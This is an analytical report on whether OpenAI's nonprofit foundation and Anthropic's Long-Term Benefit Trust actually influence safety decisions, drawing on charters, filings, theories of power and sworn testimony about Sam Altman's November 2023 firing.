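# Whether OpenAI's nonprofit and Anthropic's trust influence safety decisions: what the observable record shows

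## Who holds the mission at OpenAI and Anthropic, and what can they formally do?

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, are American AI companies that sell their products for profit and have raised very large sums from investors. Each has also given a separate body legal power over the company, on the theory that investors alone might push it to release powerful systems too fast or with too little care. OpenAI's is a nonprofit, called the OpenAI Foundation since October 2025. Anthropic's is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a panel of up to five people who hold no equity in the company.

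In this report, a mission-holder is a body with legal power over a company and a duty to the company's stated mission. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. Anthropic's is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. It is hard to determine whether either mission-holder has ever changed what its company did. A charter, which people often cite as the answer, establishes only formal power, meaning what a body may do under law, charter or contract, whether or not it has ever done it.

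### Why a public benefit corporation adds a mission-holder

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, and the directors choose the chief executive. Shareholders can also remove or sue directors. When Anthropic introduced its Trust in a 2023 post, it pointed out that only shareholders have these powers and that all of them push directors towards shareholders' financial interests.

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), a type of for-profit company under Delaware law. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing for its sale of shares to the public, a PBC's directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people whom the company materially affects, and a public purpose written into the charter. Therefore, if the board holds back a model that looks dangerous and the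 delay costs money, shareholders will struggle to win a suit claiming that the directors had to maximise profit.

Shareholders can still vote the directors out. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over the balancing duty, and those suing must together hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. A PBC's directors may consider outsiders' interests, but members of the public harmed by the company's neglect of its purpose cannot sue under this rule, so they have no means of making the directors do so.

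Anthropic's case for a mission-holder starts from the general public's inability to protect itself by negotiating price and terms, as customers and suppliers can. The public has no contract with an AI company but would suffer much of the harm from a disaster. The usual rules serve the public less well as the harm to third parties grows, and Anthropic expected the harm from AI to be larger than any before. It therefore created a new kind of stockholder, with no financial interest in the share price, and gave it the power to elect directors.

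The argument comes from a company that benefits from looking responsible, but its premise is correct under Delaware law. The remedy has a weakness. Investors can lose money if they neglect a board, while trustees have only a duty and a reputation to motivate them, and can leave a board seat empty for months without personal loss.

### OpenAI's nonprofit before and after October 2025

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. It came to need far more money for computing than donors would give, so in 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary that offered investors capped returns (at most 100 times their stake for the first investors). The nonprofit's board governed the subsidiary. In November 2023 the board had six directors, who chose their own successors and could dismiss the chief executive by majority vote. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no board seat or vote. That month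 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but four days later he was back and most of the directors who had removed him were on their way out (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

In December 2024 OpenAI's largely new board published a plan that would have ended nonprofit control. The for-profit arm would become a PBC and run the business, while the nonprofit would hold shares in the PBC and spend the proceeds on charitable work. In May 2025 OpenAI decided to keep nonprofit control. The restructuring it completed on October 28, 2025 created a PBC, OpenAI Group PBC, but left the nonprofit (called the Foundation from then on) in control of it.

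The Foundation received about 26% of the company's equity at the closing, a little less than Microsoft's share. Its control comes from special governance rights, since a stake that size would not normally confer control. It alone appoints the directors of OpenAI Group, and it can remove them. Its power over the chief executive is less direct than in 2023, because the company's own board now hires and fires the chief executive, and the Foundation acts through its choice of that board's members.

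On paper, the Foundation could replace the company's whole board. But at the closing, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the board of OpenAI Group. This overlap is the main reason to doubt that the Foundation can act as a check on the company, because most of its directors would have to remove themselves from the company's board. Delaware's terms required the Foundation to have at least two directors from outside that board within a year.

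The restructuring terms contain two further provisions that matter for safety. One requires the company's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security questions, and bars them from weighing shareholders' financial interests. Directors of a PBC would ordinarily have to balance the two. The provision still leaves room for argument, because somebody has to decide whether a question is about safety or business, and launch dates usually involve both. A director who believes that wide access to AI benefits humanity can also vote to release a model on mission grounds and fully comply with the duty.

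The other provision lets the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the Foundation's board, require the company to add safeguards, up to and including halting a model's release. The committee's chair must be a Foundation director who does not sit on the company's board, though the chair may observe that board's meetings. OpenAI announced in September 2024, before the restructuring, that the committee could delay a launch until it was satisfied on safety, but a company can withdraw such an announcement at will. In October 2025 the power became part of OpenAI's agreements with two states. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published a more direct power over model releases for its mission-holder.

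Much of the pressure for these terms came from outside the nonprofit. State attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI's nonprofit answered to Kathy Jennings of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and Rob Bonta of California, where it operates. Either could have gone to court to block the restructuring. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of California nonprofits, pressed Bonta's office to intervene, and in April 2025 former OpenAI employees, legal scholars and others signed an open letter, *Not For Private Gain*, asking both officials to keep the nonprofit in control. OpenAI changed course the next month and said it had done so after hearing from civic leaders and talking with both offices. Jennings set out her terms in a statement of no objection, and Bonta set out his in a memorandum of understanding. OpenAI has never said how much each of these pressures mattered, and its board did agree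 to the result. But the same board had proposed giving up control, so if the SSC ever stops a release, the officials who insisted on its powers will deserve part of the credit.

Under the agreements, the attorneys general receive advance notice of significant changes in governance and can enforce the commitments OpenAI made, but they have no part in decisions about individual models.

### Anthropic's Trust and its share

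Anthropic gave the Trust, which holds its mission, one formal power, the right to elect and remove certain board members, known as Class T directors. The right comes with Class T stock, which only the Trust holds. Anthropic amended its charter to create this stock when it closed its third large funding round (Series C) in 2023. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the stock is now a single share. It pays no dividends and has no expiry date.

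The Trust's right to elect Anthropic's directors grew in stages. At first it would choose one director of five, then two, then three, as time passed or as the company reached fundraising targets, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). It would choose a majority within four years regardless. Anthropic said it chose a gradual start because a young company works better with few people to consult, and because it could correct an untested design along the way. The board has since grown to seven seats, and the Trust elects four of them. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, dates its right to fill those four seats to February 2026.

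The Trust holds a majority of board seats, but in early October 2026 it had elected only three of the six serving directors, because one of its four seats had been empty since a director resigned in May. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong writer's reading of the September 2026 charter, found that the chief executive breaks a tied vote if he is a director and has no conflict of interest in the matter. While the seat was empty, the Trust's directors therefore could not have outvoted management's side on anything, though the Trust could have filled the seat at any time.

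Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees, but the remaining trustees now fill any vacancy by majority vote, after giving notice to the board's nominating committee. Zinner reports from the final prospectus that terms last one year and that trustees may renew them without limit. Legally, the Trust is a "purpose trust", which exists to pursue a purpose rather than to benefit particular people, and its purpose is the same as Anthropic's own. The trustees must use their powers so that the company responsibly balances shareholders' financial interests against its mission and the interests of the people it affects.

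Besides electing directors, the Trust has a right to advance notice of certain actions. The 2023 charter required Anthropic to notify it before actions that could significantly alter the company or its business. loops gives two examples from the September 2026 version: the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else, and the transfer of a majority of the shares. According to *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation*, another close reading on LessWrong, an earlier charter gave the Trust five calendar days to intervene in a deal that transferred half or more of the votes. To stop such a deal, the trustees would have to meet, agree that it was bad, persuade their directors to oppose it or replace those who would not, and get a board vote, all within those five days.

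The Trust also has a right to be consulted, but this right comes from company policy. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its published framework for testing models for dangerous capabilities and deciding what safeguards they need. Under the October 2024 version, the board approves changes to the policy "in consultation with" the Trust, so the trustees may give their opinion but the board decides.

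None of this lets the Trust manage the company. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it did not expect the Trust to intervene in day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy, and that the board would make the important decisions. The Trust would focus on extreme events, and would influence them by choosing directors who took them seriously. Press accounts sometimes describe its power more strongly. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) says that the Trust can stop company decisions. It can do so indirectly, through the directors it chooses, since four who agree can outvote the other three. But Anthropic's November 2026 filing says the Class T share has no vote on matters that go to stockholders generally. The filing's summary of the Trust's authority mentions electing and removing directors, but no power like the SSC's to halt a release.

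So a trustee who thinks a model is unsafe cannot order anyone to hold it back. But Anthropic's trustees are separate people from the company's directors, whereas most of the OpenAI Foundation's board members in October 2025 were also directors of the company. OpenAI's mission-holder therefore has more power but is less separate from management. Which matters more depends on the kind of disagreement. OpenAI's SSC is better equipped to stop a particular imminent launch, while a separate body like Anthropic's trust is better placed to decide that the company's leaders have gone wrong altogether.

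### Who can overrule the Trust

Anthropic regarded the Trust as an experiment, so from the start it let sufficiently large supermajorities of stockholders change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, with the required majority rising as the Trust's power grew. By late 2025 the charter required 85% of the voting stock. It also allowed such changes if holders of 75% of the founders' shares, half of the Series A preferred stock (sold to early investors) and 75% of the remaining voting preferred stock all agreed.

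People still quote the 85% figure, but it no longer describes the charter. In the September 2026 version, loops found no provision that would let other shareholders override the Trust. One clause allows Class T stock to be converted into ordinary stock, but only with the consent of the Trust and supermajorities of several other classes. loops inferred that any mechanism for dismantling the Trust must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. The inference is reasonable, since Anthropic had said in 2023 that such a mechanism existed.

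Anthropic has since gone public, which changed its share classes again. Anthropic (2026) announced that its stock began trading on November 19, 2026, and that the offering closed the next day. The cover of the amended November 17 filing describes the new classes but gives no percentage for overriding the Trust. The old alternative route is very unlikely to have survived in the same form, because it counted preferred shares, which companies normally convert to common stock when they go public.

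Two of the new share classes concern the Trust. One of them, Class F, is a single share owned by a company that belongs to Anthropic's seven co-founders. It carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, however many other shares exist, and has no claim on profits. Holders of the ordinary Class A stock share the other 49.9%. The general vote elects the three directors whom the Trust does not choose, so the founders can fill all three seats by themselves, but they cannot use it to fill the Trust's four. Lichtenberg reports that if most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote the share, its votes are split in the same proportions as those of the Class A holders.

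The Class F share also makes it harder for shareholders to override the Trust. If the trust agreement still lets some large majority of the general vote dissolve the Trust, outside investors cannot form that majority without the founders as long as the founders vote together, because everyone else combined has less than half the vote. This protects the Trust from outside investors, but makes it more dependent on the goodwill of the founders, whom it is meant to watch.

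The other new class, Class E, goes to employees other than the co-founders. It has no economic value and votes only on "certain limited matters", according to the November filing. These seem to include one of the Trust's board seats. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's reporting, says that one of the Trust's four directors is "designated". If the Trust nominates this director, or removes them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can withhold approval and send the decision to a vote of the employees. Zinner's account of the final prospectus also describes an extra approval requirement for one of the four seats.

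The Trust can freely fill three of the board's seven seats, and the founders can fill three. The seventh seat decides the majority, and to fill it the Trust needs either the committee's approval or the employees' votes. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, a co-founder and the chief executive's sister, sits on that committee. Nasdaq's rules would usually require independent directors there. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story, reports that Anthropic is exempt because the Trust elects most of its board, which makes it a "controlled company". The Trust's majority is thus the legal reason an executive can help contest the Trust's choice for the seventh seat.

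It is uncertain how the employees would vote. They work for management and hold stock, and OpenAI's staff revolted against their board in 2023, which suggests that they would side with the founders. But many people also join Anthropic because of its stated mission, and a trustee with a convincing safety case might persuade them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, takes the less hopeful view after a close reading of the October filing, concluding that the founders will largely run the company and that they and the employees together can overrule the Trust. The designated director rule explains at least part of that claim, because it would let the founders and employees deny the Trust its fourth director. That would not abolish the Trust, but it may be enough to win a particular dispute.

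Control should shift toward the Trust once the founders leave. Class F disappears when fewer than three of the seven founders have remained at Anthropic for 90 days. After that, KSL reports, the board will split into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover. The Class T share has no such end date. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic once Class F is gone. For now, the Trust shares the choice of directors with the founders and, for one seat, with the staff.

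| Who | What they may do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | Appoint and remove all directors of OpenAI Group PBC | At the October 2025 closing, seven of its eight directors also sat on the company's board |
| SSC | Require safeguards or halt a release | Acts on safety and security only |
| Attorneys general of Delaware and California | Receive notice of significant governance changes and enforce the 2025 terms | No part in individual releases |
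| Anthropic's Trust | Elect and remove four of seven directors; receive notice of certain major actions | One of the four seats is open to challenge; no role in daily management |
| Anthropic's founders (Class F) | Cast 50.1% of general votes, enough to elect three directors | Share lapses once fewer than three founders remain for 90 days |
| Anthropic's employees (Class E) | Decide a dispute over the Trust's designated director | Vote on that seat only if the nominating committee refers it to them |
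| Public shareholders (Class A) | Share 49.9% of general votes | Cannot outvote the founders while most of them agree |

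## What would show that an owner changed a decision?

A mission-holder can have extensive powers and still make no difference. Managers might want the same things it wants, or might find a way round it. To detect influence, an outsider has to compare the decision a company made with one that nobody can observe, the decision it would have made without the mission-holder. The difference between them is the mission-holder's counterfactual influence. (Neither mission-holder is an owner in the everyday sense, since neither one's power comes from a large shareholding.)

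The political scientist Robert Dahl proposed in *The Concept of Power* (1957) that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. A policeman who makes drivers turn off their route has power over them, but a man on a street corner who "commands" them to keep to the right does not, because they were going to do that anyway.

Dahl measured the amount of power, M, as a difference between two probabilities:

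M = P(B does x, if A acts) − P(B does x, if A does not act)

In his example, the Senate votes to raise taxes with probability 0.4 if the president appeals for the increase on television and 0.1 if he does not, so M is 0.3. M can also be negative. If a father's request to mow the lawn reliably makes his son go swimming instead, the father has some power over his son, but its effect is the opposite of what he asked for. A mission-holder's influence could also have an unexpected effect, such as an earlier launch than managers had planned.

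Dahl's formula compares what happens when a mission-holder acts with what happens when it does nothing, whereas counterfactual influence compares a company that has a mission-holder with the same company without one. Suppose a company with trustees would delay a risky model with probability 0.5 whether or not they objected, because managers had already taken their views into account, but would delay it with probability 0.2 if it had no trustees. Dahl's formula would then give the trustees' objection an influence of 0 (0.5 − 0.5), while the counterfactual influence of having trustees would be 0.3 (0.5 − 0.2).

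### Influence without an intervention

Anticipatory compliance occurs when managers adjust a plan because they expect the mission-holder to object. Carl Friedrich, a political scientist writing in the 1930s, called this the rule of anticipated reactions. One of his examples was the British Foreign Office, where officials discussed almost daily how the public and Parliament would react to possible moves, and avoided those likely to cause trouble. The public could still seem unimportant, because Sir Eyre Crowe, a senior official there, could recall only one case in which public opinion had forced the office to change its policy.

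*Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) shows that the rule also works the other way. If a president sends Congress only the bills it is likely to accept, they may all pass without his having any power over Congress. So managers may be taking great care not to provoke trustees who never object, and trustees may always get their way because they ask only for what managers will grant.

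Dahl faced a similar problem when he and two colleagues ranked 34 US senators by influence. They had no record of what each senator did before a vote, so they used the votes. A senator who only guessed the majority's view and voted with it, whom Dahl called a chameleon, would rank at the top. A safety committee that approves delays managers have already decided on would look influential for the same reason. Most company boards, unlike the Senate, don't publish their votes.

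Bachrach and Baratz also argued that anyone who studies only decisions will miss the issues that never come up for decision. They drew on a study of a small town whose school administrators kept quiet about their grievances because they knew the values of the town's leaders and its custom of settling everything unanimously. The trustees of an AI company might influence its staff in this way, if staff never propose a product that they expect the trustees to hate. Managers might also influence the trustees, by classifying a release as routine so that it never reaches them.

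Bachrach and Baratz answered the objection that nobody can observe a non-event by saying that a researcher can still observe the grievance and the customs that keep it quiet. Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, was unconvinced, partly because the concept of nondecisions did not separate covert control from a general bias in how a community works. Similarly, staff may never propose a reckless launch because they worry about the trustees or because they work among cautious people, and only the first reason counts as the trustees' influence.

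### From a legal power to a changed decision

To change a release by intervening, a mission-holder must have the power to intervene, know of the decision in time and use that power, and its intervention must change the decision. For example, a company might plan to release a model called Wren on June 1, while a trust has the power to delay any new model on safety grounds.

The power may not cover the case, because managers could describe Wren as an update to an existing model and the trust's lawyers might reluctantly agree.

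The trustees may not know enough, or may learn it too late. They might have known the launch date for months without hearing that Wren had helped a tester plan a cyberattack. Or they might receive the safety test results on May 30 but not be due to meet until June 4.

The trustees may be fully informed and still not act, perhaps because they think the risk is acceptable, lack the expertise to challenge the company's researchers, or fear that staff will resign if they step in.

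Finally, the trust may intervene without changing anything. Suppose it orders a two-week delay, but engineers had already found a fault that would take two weeks to fix. Wren comes out on June 15 with or without the order. Outsiders would see the company obey the trust, even though the order had no effect on the release date.

Even if each of the four links held 80% of the time, given that the earlier ones had held, trustees would change only about 41% of the releases they would have wanted to change (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

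An owner can change a decision without intervening, through anticipatory compliance. In April, the head of product might drop a plan to let Wren make purchases on its own because she expects the trustees to refuse. In May, the trustees see the revised plan and approve it without comment. They influenced the plan, but the evidence is in the April draft and her reasons for changing it. Even if she misjudged them and they would have approved the original, the trust still changed the decision, though no trustee chose that change.

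### Does unused power count as control?

People who disagree about OpenAI's nonprofit and Anthropic's Trust often disagree, without noticing, about what would show that an owner changed a decision. One side holds that a body with the legal right to replace most of a board controls the company, even if it has never used that right. Stock exchange rules define control this way, so Anthropic would count as a "controlled company" on Nasdaq even if the trustees had never disagreed with management. Trustees who choose good directors should also rarely need to remove them, so a long list of interventions might be a sign that they had chosen badly. They might have replacements in mind for an emergency and be right not to call on them.

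The other side holds that an owner proves control only by using its power against resistance. Dahl partly supports this view, since he treated a president's veto or patronage as a base of power that is inert until someone uses it. Bachrach and Baratz went further, arguing that nobody can possess power and that it exists only where two parties want different things and one gives way for fear of a penalty.

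Even a dismissal is poor evidence of power under Bachrach and Baratz's definition. They called President Truman's removal of General MacArthur in 1951 an admission of defeat, because Truman had failed to get the general's compliance by any other means. OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023 would likewise count as force rather than power. Bachrach and Baratz allowed that a penalty can deter other people, and so restore power, but noted that one milder than expected may encourage more defiance.

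The first view is right about law, but a legal right cannot by itself show that any decision changed. Requiring open resistance is too strict, because it excludes by definition cases where managers comply before anyone objects. Bachrach and Baratz's conditions for an effective threat are a better standard. Applied to the Trust, they mean that an unused right to remove directors constrains managers if they know what the trustees want, would regard losing a director as a real loss, would mind that loss more than giving up the launch, and believe that the trustees would use the right. These conditions all concern what managers think, so an outsider can look for evidence of them in drafts, messages and testimony, even if the trustees have never removed anyone. A promise to investors that the trustees will never cause trouble would be evidence against the last condition.

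### Other explanations for a cautious decision

Bachrach and Baratz imagined an armed sentry who orders a man in uniform to halt. The man halts, but he is a trained soldier who would have obeyed an unarmed sentry too, so the gun made no difference. Similarly, when an AI company delays a model and its mission-holder approves, the managers may have wanted the delay anyway.

Managers at OpenAI and Anthropic profess the same mission as the nonprofit or trust that oversees them, so the hardest rival explanation to exclude is that they would have made the same decision anyway. The best evidence against it would be a record of managers arguing for a launch before the nonprofit or trust objected. A schedule that already included the delay would support it.

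A regulator may have required the caution. This explanation is easier to check because regulators usually leave letters, deadlines or legal filings, although some of those documents stay confidential. A customer or the press may also have pushed for it. An outsider can check this by comparing dates, since a safeguard that appears two days after a damaging article is probably at least partly a response to it.

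The product may also not have been ready. The model might have performed badly, or the company might have lacked the computing capacity to serve it. Companies have a motive to present such a delay as a safety decision, because that sounds better than admitting the product isn't ready. A company's own account of a delay therefore deserves some suspicion, even when the company credits its safety committee.

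Several of these explanations can be true at once. If managers want a one-week delay and a committee insists on three weeks, the committee adds two weeks. If both want three weeks and either could have secured them alone, the committee does its job properly but doesn't change the decision. It is still a valuable backup, because it could have secured the delay if managers had wavered.

### When the chosen agree with the choosers

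Influence is also hard to detect because whoever picks the directors or trustees may pick people who already agree with them. Anthropic's board, for example, chose the first five trustees. If it chose people who trusted the founders' judgement, we should expect years of harmony between trustees and managers, whether or not the trustees could stand up to management.

Agreement can also develop after the appointment. *The Nature of Political Power*, a textbook chapter by Hubert, summarises the theorist Steven Lukes's argument that the most effective power shapes what other people want, so that no conflict ever arises. Trustees who get most of their information about AI from the company's staff might gradually come to see its risks as the staff do, even if nobody planned it.

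But a mission-holder can also influence decisions by choosing directors. Suppose a trust appoints a cautious director, and two years later her vote stops a launch. The trustees took no part in the vote and may not have known about it, but they still changed the decision if management's choice for that seat would have voted the other way. To judge an appointment, an outsider needs to know who the alternatives were and whether the new director ever opposed the chief executive. The number of seats a trust has filled is a much weaker guide.

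### Four tests for a piece of evidence

Nobody can rerun a release without the mission-holder to see whether the decision would change. Social scientists who face this problem in a single historical case often use process tracing, in which they search the sequence of events for evidence that fits one explanation better than its rivals. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) sorts this evidence into four tests, based on what passing or failing each one implies about a claim.

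| Test | If the claim passes | If the claim fails |
|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | It becomes slightly more plausible | It becomes slightly less plausible |
| Hoop | It survives, but remains unproven | It is out |
| Smoking gun | It is confirmed | It loses some ground |
| Doubly decisive | It is confirmed and its rivals are out | It is out |

Anthropic's policy of consulting the Trust before the board changes the Responsible Scaling Policy is a straw in the wind. The policy makes it slightly more likely that trustees shaped a given revision, but people often consult others and then ignore them. Collier's own example of a straw in the wind comes from the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which a dog does nothing on the night a racehorse disappears. This suggests that the dog knew the visitor but does not establish who the visitor was.

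A hoop test sets a condition that a claim must meet to avoid being ruled out. A claim that the Trust's directors outvoted a united management side over a release in July 2026 would fail, because the Trust had left a seat vacant that month and its directors lacked the votes. Two of Dahl's conditions for A to have power over B also make good hoop tests: A's action must come before B's response, and the two must be connected. Dahl imagined a company president whose officials carry out every policy he announces. An investigator then discovers that the head of sales had first suggested each one. Dated records of who proposed what would settle many arguments about AI companies too.

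An email could be a smoking gun. Suppose OpenAI's chief executive wrote to staff just before a launch, "The model is ready and I wanted to ship it, but the Safety and Security Committee has refused." That would confirm that the committee influenced the launch. Not finding such an email would weaken the claim only slightly, because companies rarely publish internal messages.

Complete minutes might confirm or rule out that the committee intervened. They could confirm it by showing that managers voted to launch a finished model, with no outside pressure to wait, and that the committee then overruled them. If the minutes recorded no objection from the committee, they would rule it out. But even complete minutes could miss anticipatory compliance, where managers expect an objection and drop the riskier plan before anyone calls a meeting.

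Collier notes that single tests this strong are rare in social science, but that researchers can sometimes combine weaker tests to the same effect. Holmes clears two suspects with hoop tests, and several straw-in-the-wind tests then point to the horse, which had kicked its trainer to death. This method works less well on corporate decisions because, as a 2019 addendum to Collier's article says, rival explanations do not always exclude one another. A software fault and a committee's concerns can both delay a launch. Ruling out the regulator and the press as causes would not prove that the committee was responsible.

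Which test a piece of evidence belongs to also depends on what the investigator already knows. A company's public thanks to its safety committee after a delay would be only a straw in the wind, or weak evidence, if the company thanks the committee after every launch. The thanks would count for much more if the company had never thanked the committee before and the statement named a specific safeguard that the committee had demanded.

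### Four grades of evidence

The tests measure how much a fact would prove if it were true. An outsider also has to ask how well established the fact is and whether it is relevant to influence at all. Claims about OpenAI's nonprofit and Anthropic's trust fall into four grades.

A claim is documented if it rests on sworn testimony or on a record, such as a charter, minutes or a signed agreement. Witnesses under oath can still misremember events in their own favour, but they risk prosecution if they lie.

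A claim counts as attributed if it depends on an anonymous source or on someone with an interest in the answer. Examples are a former employee telling a reporter that trustees blocked a launch, and a company blog post crediting its own committee with a safeguard. An interested source may be telling the truth, and may be the only person who knows what happened.

Evidence is compatible if it fits equally well whether or not the owner influenced the decision. If a committee reviews a model and the launch then slips by a month, the committee may have caused the delay, or the engineers may have needed more time.

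If nobody has disclosed whether an owner changed a decision, the lack of disclosure counts against a claim of influence only to the extent that outsiders would probably have heard about any influence.

Each grade applies to a single claim, not a whole episode. The claim that OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 is documented, but the claim that concern about safety moved the directors needs its own evidence. A well-documented fact can also be weak evidence of influence. A trustee's career in AI safety may be thoroughly documented and still be only a straw in the wind, while an anonymous account of a blocked launch would be a smoking gun if somebody could confirm it.

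## What did the firing and return of Sam Altman in November 2023 show?

OpenAI's nonprofit has used its most drastic power, firing the chief executive, once. Its board fired Sam Altman on November 17, 2023 and agreed to take him back on November 21. Much of the best evidence about those days comes from the lawsuit *Musk v. Altman*. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued in 2024, accusing Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of abandoning the charity's mission and enriching themselves. His lawyers questioned under oath most of the people involved in the firing.

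Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI produced a good deal of sworn testimony about the firing, but no court has decided which witnesses to believe. On May 18, 2026, a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed and dismissed his claims, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The Decoder (2026) noted from the verdict form that the jury answered questions only about the time limit. Musk said he would appeal.

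### From the vote to the return

The nonprofit had six directors. Altman, Brockman (the chair) and Ilya Sutskever (the chief scientist) worked at OpenAI. The other three were the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora. OpenAI (2023) described these three as independent directors without equity in the company. They needed the vote of at least one director who worked at OpenAI to reach a majority of four.

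Sutskever became the fourth vote to remove Altman. He testified that he had considered doing so for at least a year, but that it was not feasible until several directors had left and most of those remaining were not obviously friendly with Altman. The board had the legal power to remove Altman throughout, but its members could use that power only after the board's membership changed.

The independent directors asked Sutskever for evidence, and he wrote a 52-page memo. He confirmed at trial that in it he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent the memo only to the independent directors, in an email designed to disappear.

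On Thursday, November 16, the four directors signed a document dismissing Altman and naming Murati interim chief executive, according to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026). They announced the decision on Friday. Their statement gave one reason, that Altman had hindered the board's work because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". They also removed Brockman as chair but expected him to stay at the company. He quit the same day, and *AI coup* (SiliconANGLE, 2023) cited a report that three more people had left, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki.

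Over the weekend the directors explored several ways to resolve the crisis. Altman believed they wanted him back, since he later texted Murati to ask why they had been saying so all weekend. The board also held a call with Anthropic about a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI. Sutskever testified that he was very unhappy about the idea and that the other directors were much more supportive. Toner disputes this in a correction quoted by the Marketing AI Institute, and she denies having arranged the call. By Sutskever's account, the talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

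On Sunday the board replaced Murati, who was trying to rehire Altman, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. The directors issued a second statement standing by their decision to fire Altman. Murati and Altman exchanged 78 text messages between Sunday evening and Monday morning, and around 2.30 a.m. she told him things were going very badly. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had offered to hire all of OpenAI's employees to work under Altman at Microsoft.

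More than 750 employees, nearly the whole company, then signed a letter threatening to quit and join the new Microsoft subsidiary. Murati's name came first, and Sutskever had signed by Monday morning. That morning, Murati texted Microsoft's chief technology officer that they were "close to having the board resign".

The board agreed on November 21 to rehire Altman and Brockman. Fortune (2023) reported that when Altman formally resumed his post on November 29, he announced that Sutskever would no longer be a director. Toner and McCauley resigned. Of the four who had voted to fire Altman, only D'Angelo kept his seat. The new directors were Bret Taylor, a technology executive who became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary.

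### Was it a safety intervention?

The directors' first statement cited a lack of candour by Altman, and they never said that OpenAI was about to release something dangerous. In December 2023 the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the firing. The firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews. According to the summary of its findings that OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale concluded that the statement gave the directors' reasons accurately. It attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust between Altman and the board, and not to concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors, customers or partners.

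That seems to settle the matter, until one reads what the directors had stopped trusting Altman about. In a deposition reproduced by Heath (2026), in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, a lawyer put six incidents to McCauley, and she agreed that each had contributed to the firing. Four of them concerned safety:

- Altman dragged his feet over adding an AI safety expert to the board.
- He said that the company's safety board, an internal panel that reviewed models before release, had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, and the directors came to doubt it.
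- He did not disclose that a test of GPT-4 had gone out in India without that panel's review.
- He said that the legal department had told him GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version of the model, did not need the review.

The other two were his failure to tell the board about ChatGPT before its release and a false report that McCauley wanted Toner to leave the board.

More witnesses have spoken about the GPT-4 Turbo incident than about the other safety items. Murati testified that Altman had falsely told her the legal department had exempted a new model from review (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). She checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and found that his account did not match Altman's. To be safe, she made sure the model went through the panel.

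If that is right, an executive protected the safety review, and the nonprofit's board had no part in it. Musk's lawyers asked David Schizer, an expert witness they had hired and a former dean of Columbia Law School, to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. Schizer replied that a nonprofit board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, Piedmont Exedra reports. He may be right about a board's duty, but Murati's testimony contradicts the assumption that nobody reviewed the model.

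Sutskever's evidence on the same incident is weak. He relied on Murati, never spoke to Kwon, and admitted under questioning that he did not know whether Altman had supported or opposed the review. He said the experience had taught him the importance of first-hand knowledge. According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, Altman testified that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he was not trying to deceive the board.

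McCauley and WilmerHale can both be right, because directors may stop trusting a chief executive over what he told them about safety reviews without thinking that any particular model is dangerous. A part-time board learns about models mostly from the people who build them. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) reports that Toner found out about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was used to the board "not being very informed about things". The directors were trying to fix this by replacing Altman, whom they depended on for information.

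Messages from that weekend support this reading. In Sunday's statement, the directors called the firing the only way to defend OpenAI's mission and said that Altman's lack of transparency had undermined their ability to supervise the company. Murati texted Altman that night that the directors did not care if everyone quit and just did not want his "hand on agi" (artificial general intelligence). She was paraphrasing people she disagreed with during a crisis, so the wording may be unfair to them. But she wrote it years before the trial. The text also describes a fear about who would control the technology, which is broader than product safety and closer to the nonprofit's mission.

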